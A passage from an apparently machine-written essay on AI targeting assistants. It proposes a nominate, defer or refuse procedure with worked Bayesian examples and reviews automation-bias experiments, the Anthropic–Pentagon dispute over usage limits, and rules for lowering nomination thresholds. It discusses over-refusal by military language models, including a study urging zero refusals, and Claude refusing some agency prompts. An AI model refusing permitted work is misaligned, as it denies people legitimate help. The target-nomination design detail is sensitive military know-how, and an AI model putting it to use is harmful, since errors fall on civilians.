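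*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists ways other designers extended the idea: systems that simulate the consequences of an action before allowing it, methods for proving that a governor follows its rules, and hybrids of learned models and symbolic rules. It also notes that such governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes adding a running total of how far the system's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. A targeting assistant needs something similar, because a list can contain hundreds of wrong nominations even if each one passed its own test.

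### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below is based on the law and methods above, and combines written rules with estimated probabilities. No armed force is known to have adopted it as doctrine. The assistant can nominate a person, refuse to, or ask a question.

| Situation | Response | Recipient | Default until someone answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability is above the threshold, but the evidence is mixed or depends on one record | Flag: nominate, and state the doubt and the best available check | The operator reviewing the nomination | Not approved |
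| The probability is below the threshold, and a practicable check could change the outcome | Defer, with one specific question | A named analyst or collection team | Treat as a civilian |
| The file is unlike the cases used to train and test the assistant | Defer, without a score | An analyst who knows the area | Treat as a civilian |
| The probability is below the threshold, and no practicable check would help | Refuse to nominate | The person who asked | Treat as a civilian |
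| There is no evidence about the individual, only about their sex, age, family or district | Refuse to nominate | The person who asked | Treat as a civilian |
| A specific sign suggests that the person is protected or out of the fight | Refuse, and withdraw any pending nomination | The operator and the commander, at once | Hold any attack |
| Someone tells the assistant to hide doubt or skip verification | Refuse the instruction | The person who gave it and a legal adviser | Keep the doubt on file and do not nominate |

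If more than one row applies, the assistant should choose the most protective response. A man who has just raised his hands belongs in the sixth row, even if his score is 96 per cent.

Silence never counts as approval. An analyst who doesn't answer may be asleep, overloaded or dead, and none of these makes the driver more likely to be a fighter. If the deadline passes, the assistant can repeat the question or send it to somebody else, but the driver stays off the list. If silence counted as approval, approvals would be easier to get when analysts were too busy to answer.

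The fifth row prevents the assistant from presenting a base rate as evidence. If one in five men on a street is a fighter, each has a 20 per cent chance of being one before anybody has learned anything about him. If the share were 96 per cent, a probability threshold alone would let the assistant nominate every man on the street, and the force would be attacking people because of where they live.

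When the assistant defers, it has to ask a question that the recipient can answer, such as "Whose voice is on the call of 3 March?" If it only marks the case "uncertain" or asks the analyst to "review this file", the analyst has to work out what is missing and can easily send the file back unchanged. A flag has to be just as specific, because an operator can't check a general warning that the data may be unreliable.

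### One man, several observations

In an invented case, a drone films a man carrying bags into a house on three nights. Analysts can think of only two realistic explanations. He may be a fighter bringing ammunition, or a medical worker bringing supplies to patients. From the footage and his phone records, the assistant puts the probability that he is a fighter at 70 per cent. The threshold is 95 per cent, and nobody is in immediate danger.

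The probability that the man is a fighter is below the threshold, but a check could help, so the assistant defers. It writes to the surveillance analyst: "I have not nominated this man. I estimate a 70 per cent chance that he is a fighter and a 30 per cent chance that he is a medical worker. Where does he collect the bags? We should treat him as a civilian until this is settled."

Suppose the analyst sees him collect the bags from a yard where the group stores ammunition. Medical workers also go there because a pharmacy uses the yard, but a fighter is six times as likely to visit. The odds that he is a fighter rise from 7:3 to 42:3, or about 93 per cent. The assistant still defers: "I have not nominated him because the probability that he is a fighter is 93 per cent, below the threshold of 95. A pharmacy also uses the yard. Can anyone see what is in the bags?"

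About seven in every 100 men with this record would be medical workers, so a busy operator should not round the 93 per cent up. Even weak evidence could now take the estimate past the threshold. If the man has also changed his phone, which is twice as common among fighters, the odds that he is a fighter double to 28 to 1, or about 97 per cent. The assistant then nominates him with a flag: "The probability that he is a fighter is 97 per cent, but only 93 without the phone change, which is weak evidence. Nobody has seen inside the bags, and they should be checked before you decide."

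Now suppose the analyst had first seen the man on camera dressing someone's wound instead of visiting the yard. Fighters give first aid too, but a medical worker is four times as likely to be seen doing it. The odds that he is a fighter fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of about 37 per cent. The assistant refuses the nomination and immediately tells the operator and the commander: "I have refused this nomination. I estimate a 37 per cent chance that he is a fighter. He was treating a wounded person and may be a protected medical worker. Hold any attack on him."

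If the analyst sees both the yard and the wound, the probability is about 78 per cent, provided that the two signs are independent. The assistant still refuses, although it deferred at 70 per cent, because a specific sign of protection needs an explanation. Someone might establish, for example, that the man treating a patient is a fighter who was bandaging a comrade. Without this requirement, three or four weak signs, such as a new phone and a change of address, could outweigh the sight of him treating a patient.

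### Objections to refusal

Refusing is the most disputed of the three responses, partly because it may seem wrong for a program to overrule the commander, who is responsible for the attack. The legal duties bind people and not software, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also notes. Under the proposed procedure, refusing doesn't overrule the commander, who can still decide to attack on other evidence, within the law. But the commander can't make the assistant nominate the target, because a nomination might lead people later in the process to believe that the software had found independent support for the attack.

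The commander may also have information that the assistant lacks, for instance from an informant whose reports are too secret to enter into the system. If the commander can add the report to the file after all, the assistant can recalculate and may no longer have a reason to refuse. If not, the commander can record the decision as their own and note that the assistant refused. This takes some time, but it keeps the assistant from giving an unexplained "97 per cent" based on a secret report that nobody else can check.

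A more serious objection is that refusals may get soldiers killed. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, written for EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask. The 31 public models tested answered between 1.5 and 66.7 per cent of them, and one model flatly refused 98.2 per cent. The veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Even so, a soldier who needs to understand how an enemy uses explosives has good reason to be angry at a model that won't discuss violence.

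FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that military models should aim for zero refusals, but their evidence concerns requests for information. It does not support an assistant that nominates people as targets whenever it is asked. Their scoring separates models that refuse because a topic is unsafe from models that lack the knowledge to answer. Most refusals in the proposed procedure come from a lack of knowledge. If the assistant has no evidence about whether a man is a fighter, it is accurate to say so, and a made-up answer would not help the soldier.

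Some refusals will nevertheless protect fighters. Of 100 men who each have a 37 per cent chance of being a fighter, about 37 are fighters, and some of them may later kill soldiers or civilians. States accepted this risk when they adopted the doubt rule. The risk is hardest to accept when an attack seems imminent, but soldiers at a checkpoint can respond to an accelerating van without the assistant nominating the driver as a target. They need the assistant to warn them quickly about what its sensors detect, and it should not delay that warning because it refuses to classify the driver.

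Users who meet too many refusals may turn to a worse tool, such as an old target list or a chatbot with no access to the original records. This is a good reason to keep refusals narrow and to explain them, so that users can correct a mistaken reason. Models vary widely in how well they explain refusals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight language models 322 prompts that sought violations of the law of armed conflict. Some models gave only a terse no, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best at explaining, gave reasons in 80 per cent of its refusals.

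Those prompts were openly unlawful, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. An assistant will more often receive an ordinary file with one bad record in it, so doing well on those prompts is weak evidence that it would refuse at the right time. The risk that people will use worse tools instead does not justify removing refusals altogether, because an assistant that nominated anyone as a target on request would itself be one of those worse tools.

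### Refusing to nominate and withholding information

An assistant that refuses to nominate the driver usually makes the people around him safer, but one that withholds information may put them in more danger. Suppose a commander has strong evidence from other sources that a building is a weapons store and asks how far the blast from a particular bomb would reach. If the model declines every question about explosives, the commander has to guess, and there may be a school 80 metres away. A model that won't discuss an ongoing attack may also endanger people, because it won't mention that the driver gave his phone away.

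A refusal should therefore apply only to the nomination. The operator should still be able to see the records about the driver, the evidence that he isn't a fighter, and anything that suggests civilians are nearby. Commanders have to consider the information available to them, and they can't consider what the assistant hides. If the assistant lacks any of this information, it should say so, because an empty field for nearby civilians could look like a finding that there are none.

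The driver's location is the hardest case. An analyst may need it to find out who has his phone, but a pilot could use it to kill him. Withholding it from everyone would block the check that might clear him. A workable compromise is to give the location to the analyst doing the check, marked "not nominated", and keep it out of the software that plans strikes, though somebody could still copy the coordinates by hand. If the driver is near a building the force plans to attack for other reasons, the strike planners need to know that a person is there, and the assistant should tell them to count him as a civilian.

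## Keeping doubt visible to the person who decides

When the assistant nominates the van driver as a target but flags doubt about whether he may be attacked, the flag protects him only if the operator looks into that doubt before approving. Whether the operator does so depends on what evidence they can access and how the screen presents the assistant's conclusion.

### Two checks on a nomination

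The operator can apply what Wolf calls a plausibility test, which means looking at some of the data behind the nomination and asking whether the nomination seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace how the software combined all its signs in the time that military operations allow, so the operator has to rely on judgement or even gut feeling. How well the test works probably depends on the time available, the operators' training and working hours, and how easy the software is to understand.

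The operator can also check the assistant's output against evidence that the software has not used. If the assistant worked from call records, for instance, the operator can listen to a call to find out whose voice is on it. This check depends on the quality of the new evidence and on the operator interpreting it correctly.

Wolf doesn't rank the two checks, but new evidence usually adds more. An operator who rereads the records that misled the assistant can easily make the same mistake. If a model flags a displaced family's new address, SIM cards and chat groups as suspicious, a tired analyst probably will too. A voice recording can contradict the records because it doesn't depend on them.

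The Israeli officer who opened the spreadsheet titled "finals" applied a plausibility test, which exposed an error that a second sensor might have missed. Some new evidence, by contrast, is nearly worthless. Lavender's operators reportedly checked that each nominated person was male. If 95 of every 100 wrongly nominated people are men, that check can catch at most five of them.

### The arithmetic of human review

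Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are wrong. The table shows what different reviewers would approve. All the numbers are invented. The last row uses the voice check from the earlier example, in which the analyst heard the man's own voice for 80 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians.

| Reviewer | Correct nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Wrong share of approvals |
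|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Catches a tenth of the errors and rejects 5% of the rest | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |
| Catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the rest | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Approves only after hearing the man's own voice | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |

The reviewer who catches half of the errors approves 905 people, and 5.5 per cent of them are not lawful targets. The one who catches only a tenth approves 945, and the list is hardly better than if nobody had reviewed it. In both cases the force can truthfully report that a human checked every nomination. The voice check works far better, but it prevents the force from attacking 180 fighters, at least until somebody finds other evidence about them.

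A second reviewer who reads the same records on the same screen as the first may approve all 50 of the wrong nominations that the first one missed. If the two reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, 25 wrong nominations would remain, about 3 per cent of the approvals.

To measure how often its reviewers catch errors, a force needs cases with known answers, such as test cases planted among the real ones. It can't work this out by counting rejections, because it doesn't know which rejections were right.

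### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had before. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

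When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and the 423 American online volunteers in the second did so in 67 per cent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72 per cent to 54 per cent in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants changed 65 per cent of the answers disputed by a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, and 68 per cent of those disputed by a humanoid with facial expressions.

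These effects are large, but participants had reason to defer. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, which is close to guessing, so it was reasonable to follow a competent-sounding adviser. Nobody told them during the task who had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was random. They also had to rely on memory, whereas an analyst can reopen a file. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and call for tests with experts.

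Advice seems to matter less when people can see the answer for themselves. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot scenes with and without an AI that labels what is on the screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. But membership of an armed group is seldom visible, so reviewing the van driver's file is probably closer to the drone task.

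Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy within seven or ten seconds. Participants then usually received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst described as either extensively tested or still in training, and could change their answer. Overall, they changed 23 per cent of the answers on which they received advice.

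People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer when given AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer was sometimes right, so these are not error rates, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers more deferential than no training.

### How far volunteers stand in for officers

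In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. The two groups performed differently, although Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect soldiers to differ from the public on this task. In the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the civilians barely reacted to this description.

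The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, so they had advice in about 519 easier rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping that answer isn't rejecting the advice.

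In quick visual identification, then, young civilians seem to follow a machine's mistakes about twice as often as future officers do. The reason is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI, scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52, and took the survey three years later, but neither AI background nor practice scores had a significant effect in the statistical model. The survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, also can't show whether the cadets would stay as cautious during a night shift with hundreds of files.

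Long experience with a good assistant may even reduce that caution. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose that developers halve the assistant's errors, from 100 in 1,000 nominations to 50, but reviewers who used to catch half of the errors now approve everything. The share of approvals that are wrong falls only from 5.5 to 5 per cent.

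The largest of these studies of military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced the aversion. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, and more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky, who ran the experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

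This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But reviewers can be reluctant to approve nominations without being able to spot the wrong ones. If they reject 30 per cent of both correct and wrong nominations, they approve 700 of the 1,000, and 70 of those are wrong. Fewer civilians are exposed to attack, but 10 per cent of the approved nominations are still wrong. An explanation that raises approvals improves the list only if it raises them more for correct nominations than for wrong ones. People in an experiment may also take more care than operators with a long list to clear. According to press reports, reviews of Lavender's nominations took about 20 seconds.

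### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People can also misread innocent behaviour without software. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, at a house in the city. The target was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. US forces feared another bombing and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. They followed Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours. He was doing his ordinary work, driving colleagues around and loading containers of water, but they thought he was preparing an attack.

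The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and published the main findings that November. Said found no violation of the law of war and attributed the mistake to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. None of these findings involves an AI classifier. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, but the strike team did not notice, and Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. Said recommended stronger measures against confirmation bias, including people in the strike cell whose job is to challenge its conclusions.

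An aid worker is about as likely as a bomber to drive across town, pick up passengers and load containers. Under Bayes' rule, such observations should hardly have changed the probability that Ahmadi was a bomber, however many accumulated over eight hours of surveillance. A targeting assistant could help by displaying how common each sign is among civilians. It could do harm if it showed "possible car bomb" first and presented everything after it as supporting detail.

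Crews sometimes also reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A sensible rule would therefore let one reviewer reject a nomination alone, but require new evidence and a second person to overrule a sign that someone is a civilian.

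### What the review screen should show

Said recommends having challengers in the strike cell, which gives some support to showing the civilian explanation first. For the van driver, the top line might read, "He may have sold this phone in April. Its overnight location changed that month." The evidence against him would appear below. War on the Rocks (2026) warns of AI workflows that narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice to make, and a screen that shows only the hostile reading does this. The civilian explanation has to be specific, because reviewers will soon skip a standard sentence about possible civilian status. It also has to be plausible, because a far-fetched explanation could make the hostile reading look stronger by comparison.

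Order probably matters less if both explanations appear together. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser, then faced an imaginary choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. Thirty changed their answer after advice to minimise total deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Robot and human advisers had about the same influence. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations at the same time. The dilemma was about values, so the study is only indirect evidence on how people judge who someone is.

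Another option is to withhold the recommendation until the reviewer has judged the file. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this and cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing people to think more analytically reduced overtrust in AI advice about planning healthy meals. Yet in Holbrook and colleagues' own drone experiments, participants gave their answer first and still usually changed it when the robot disagreed. Because a first judgement protects nobody if the reviewer can quietly replace it, the software should save it. If that judgement was "civilian", it should stand until someone produces evidence that the reviewer had not seen, and the machine's disagreement should not count as such evidence.

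Withholding the assistant's recommendation also fails if the queue contains only people it nominated, since the arrival of a file then reveals the recommendation. The queue needs to include files on people the assistant did not nominate, which takes up reviewers' time.

The case for showing ranges instead of single scores rests mostly on reasoning. Two files may both display 95 per cent, although the plausible range is 93 to 97 for one and 60 to 99 for the other. A reviewer who sees only the score will treat them alike. The cadets responded to information about testing, which suggests that trained people can use a statement about reliability, but the civilians did not, which suggests that others may ignore it. Some reviewers will also look only at the top of the range. The software can keep this from deciding the outcome by requiring the bottom of the range to meet the nomination threshold,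 so that the second file doesn't qualify.

A required written reason is similarly plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A box marked "reason for approval" may not do this, because a busy reviewer can paste "consistent with intelligence" into every form. A better question is "What evidence, other than the assistant's, suggests that this man is a fighter?" If the reviewer has no answer, the nomination should wait. The software should require a reason only for approvals, because making rejection take more typing than approval would encourage reviewers to approve.

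These measures only work if reviewers have enough time. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. The experiments don't establish a safe number of cases per hour, so a force should base its cap on how long each review takes. If opening the records, listening to a call and writing a reason takes ten minutes, one reviewer can handle six files an hour, and 1,000 nominations take about 167 hours of review. Ten reviewers would need nearly 17 hours each, which means at least two shifts, so a commander who wants the list sooner has to find more reviewers.

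## Who sets the rules and who may change them

A commander who wants a longer list of targets can find more reviewers, but lowering the nomination threshold is quicker. This may only require changing one number in a settings menu, and operators would notice only that more names were arriving. A force therefore has to settle in advance who controls the threshold, who decides which classes of people count as targets, on what grounds the assistant refuses, and who may override a refusal.

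### Four decisions that need an owner

The defence ministry should control the list of classes. Whether an armed group's accountant may be attacked depends on how the state reads the law, and two brigades in the same war shouldn't read it differently. A commander who knows the local group may narrow the list for an operation, for example by leaving out the group's cooks, but should not add to it. Legal advisers should draft the definitions, and the ministry should explain in writing if it rejects their draft. The developer should not decide whom a state may attack, but it knows which definition was used to label the training data, so it has to warn the ministry when a new class falls outside that definition.

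It is harder to decide who should set the threshold, because each candidate knows only part of what it depends on. Developers can measure how often the assistant is right when it states 95 per cent confidence, but they have no special knowledge of the harm a missed fighter would do. Legal advisers can say that a threshold is too low to be lawful, but the law doesn't help them choose between 94 and 96 per cent. Commanders know what the force loses by waiting, which is why Schmitt and Thurnher would let them adjust an autonomous weapon's setting, but they may also be under orders to produce more targets. The ministry could reasonably set a minimum and record the ratio of harms it is based on, while letting commanders use a higher threshold whenever they like.

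Most grounds for refusal restate the law, so legal advisers should write them and the ministry should own them. Commanders shouldn't be able to switch them off, because some exist to check a commander's own instructions. The developer also matters, because a general-purpose language model comes with refusals from its original training, which can occur where nobody wanted them. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A force should ask for a list of known refusals before it buys a model, and test for others.

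The power to override belongs to the commander, who answers for the attack and can act in time. Under the procedure proposed earlier, nobody can make the assistant nominate a target, so overriding a refusal means attacking on other evidence. The ministry is usually too far away. The legal adviser should learn of every override, before the attack if possible, but only advises. The developer is the worst candidate, because its staff don't decide on the attack and may not even have clearance to know about it. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed something close to a developer override at a meeting in December 2025, when it told officials that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its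 usage terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Those usage terms led to the most public dispute so far over who sets the limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The same court's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the department's position as being that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

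Neither restriction clearly covered a targeting assistant. Anthropic's military terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Claude worked alongside Maven while both restrictions were in force. The warfare is not autonomous, at least on paper, if a human accepts or rejects each nomination, but this is less clear if the human approves everything within seconds. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a senior official's complaint that the limits had considerable grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately.

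Defense Secretary Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were in tension, since the label is for companies that endanger national security and the Act would be used because Anthropic was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the military, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

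The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down the designation under one of the laws. Undisputed evidence showed that once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its usage terms bind the department only as a contract.

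On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read that law as covering anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

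Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). So at the start of December, only one of the two designations stands.

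In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported the department's plan. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, confirmed in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and replaced Claude in Maven with other models. A court win for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back, because Lin also held that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

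### What other developers allow

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's published account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This resembles Anthropic's first restriction on paper, but the department writes its own policy, so it could loosen OpenAI's limit without asking OpenAI. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press.

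In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship with the military, based on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain and in which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all appear. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and in September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports of such surveillance. Microsoft could do this because it ran those services itself, whereas Anthropic had no such control over models on the Pentagon's networks. A force that rents its assistant through a supplier's cloud should find out before a war whether the supplier can withdraw it.

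These terms are so general that a supplier could comply with all of them while its model nominated people at a threshold of 60 per cent.

### Should the government or the developer set the limits?

The case for letting the government set the rules starts with accountability. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, who answer to its owners. The state also bears legal responsibility for its attacks, and soldiers need the same rules whichever company's software they use. If companies may forbid lawful uses they dislike, one could forbid the use of its software to defend an ally. The appeals court's majority, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), raised a practical worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

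The developer's case is that a manufacturer may say what its product isn't fit for. Amodei wrote to the department in January that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military expertise. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers. "Lawful" is also a less stable limit than it sounds, because much depends on how the government's lawyers read the law. But Anthropic's objections weren't purely technical. In its public refusal, the company also said that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values, and elected officials can fairly claim to be better placed than a company to judge that.

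Most of this is compatible, because a government can decide what its forces may do while a developer decides what to sell. The conflict becomes serious when a developer could interfere with a system already in use, or when the government punishes a refusal to sell by doing more than ending the contract. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated a threat. A supplier in that position has a reason to keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, which a force most needs to know when it sets a threshold. But only a few companies make the best models, and if they all refused the same use, they would in effect be making national policy.

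A sensible contract for a targeting assistant would require the developer to disclose known failures and unsuitable uses before the sale. The developer could decline to sell at that point, but could not alter or withdraw the version in use during an operation. The ministry would test each new version before accepting it.

### Human judgement in US policy, and the people who apply it

The main US policy on human judgement is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last overhauled in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no fixed amount. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so software that only proposes names to an analyst falls largely outside it. For such software, the Law of War Manual's requirement of an honest and genuine belief matters more.

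In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Once suppliers' restrictions disappear, the main limit on what an assistant may do is the law as the department's own lawyers read it. Requiring a legal adviser to review every change to the rules gives little protection if advisers expect to lose their posts for objecting. When Hegseth dismissed the military services' top lawyers in February 2025, he said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The following month, news organisations reported plans to close the Pentagon's office for reducing civilian harm and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required by law. Their staff were among the few people whose job was to ask how often attacks hit the wrong person.

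The ICRC recommends that the people using decision-support software, not the software itself, make the legal judgements, and that they have enough time, training and information from other sources to assess an output before relying on it. A non-binding, US-led political declaration on military AI, which dozens of states have endorsed since 2023, calls for similar training against automation bias. It also calls for senior officials to oversee uses with serious consequences, which would clearly include lowering the threshold at which software proposes people as targets.

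### A rule for lowering the threshold

Anyone in the chain of command should be able to raise the threshold at once. Only a named senior official at the ministry, who isn't responsible for producing targets, should be able to lower it, at a commander's written request and never below the legal minimum. The request should state:

- The old and new thresholds, with the ratio of harms each implies (19 to 1 for 95 per cent, 9 to 1 for 90).
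- The expected number of additional wrong nominations, as estimated by the people who test the assistant. If the change adds 400 people with an average probability of 92 per cent (invented figures), about 32 of them will not be lawful targets.
- What has changed in the war to justify this. "We need more targets" is not a reason, although press reports suggest that demand for targets drove changes to Lavender's threshold.
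- The date on which the old threshold returns. Nominations that met only the lower one should then lapse unless new evidence supports them.

The legal adviser should add a written opinion. An adviser who objects should be able to send the objection to an inspector general or a parliamentary committee, because the pressure for targets sometimes comes from the ministry, as it did before the Minab strike. Every operator, every reviewer and any ally that receives the list should hear of a rule change before the next shift. The testers also need to know, because their old error rates no longer apply.

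The same rule has to cover changes that lower the threshold in effect without changing the number. Adding a class of targets or deleting a ground for refusal does this, and a new version of the model can too. Suppose the old version gave a certain kind of file 90 per cent and the new one gives it 95, although the evidence is the same and the old figure was right. The threshold is still set at 95, but the assistant now lists people it used to leave off. Whoever installs the new version should therefore run the old files through it first and treat any unexplained rise in nominations as a request to lower the threshold.

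Lowering the threshold affects everyone the assistant searches, including people who threaten nobody, and that decision can wait a few hours for the ministry to add a second signature. Commanders may object that this is too slow in a war, but a commander facing an urgent threat can use the power to override instead.

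## Training a model to act on doubt

A ministry can set the nomination threshold at 95 per cent, but a language model won't keep to it unless developers train it to or add an external check. Otherwise, language models tend to answer whatever people ask. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 per cent of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Of the models' 471 answers to questions that left out something essential, such as whom the question was about, only 27 mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. If the van driver's file reads "he moved the crates on Friday" and names two men, such a model would probably pick one of them without mentioning the ambiguity.

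Researchers say a model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer. A targeting assistant that abstains from classifying someone would defer or refuse, as in the procedure proposed earlier.

### Examples labelled "cannot be determined"

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to train it on example files paired with the right response, which for many files is "cannot be determined". Ordinary training data may contain few examples of this kind. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the Tülu 3 family of models after each stage of training. The stage in which the models learned to imitate example answers made them worse at detecting missing context, possibly because few of the examples lacked context.

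Some examples can come from past investigations, but the label has to reflect only the evidence in the file at the time. Suppose an analyst learned in May that the driver had sold his phone in April. Labelling the earlier file "civilian" would teach the model to guess, because nothing in that file revealed the sale. The label should be "cannot be determined", and developers should store the later finding separately to check the model's probabilities.

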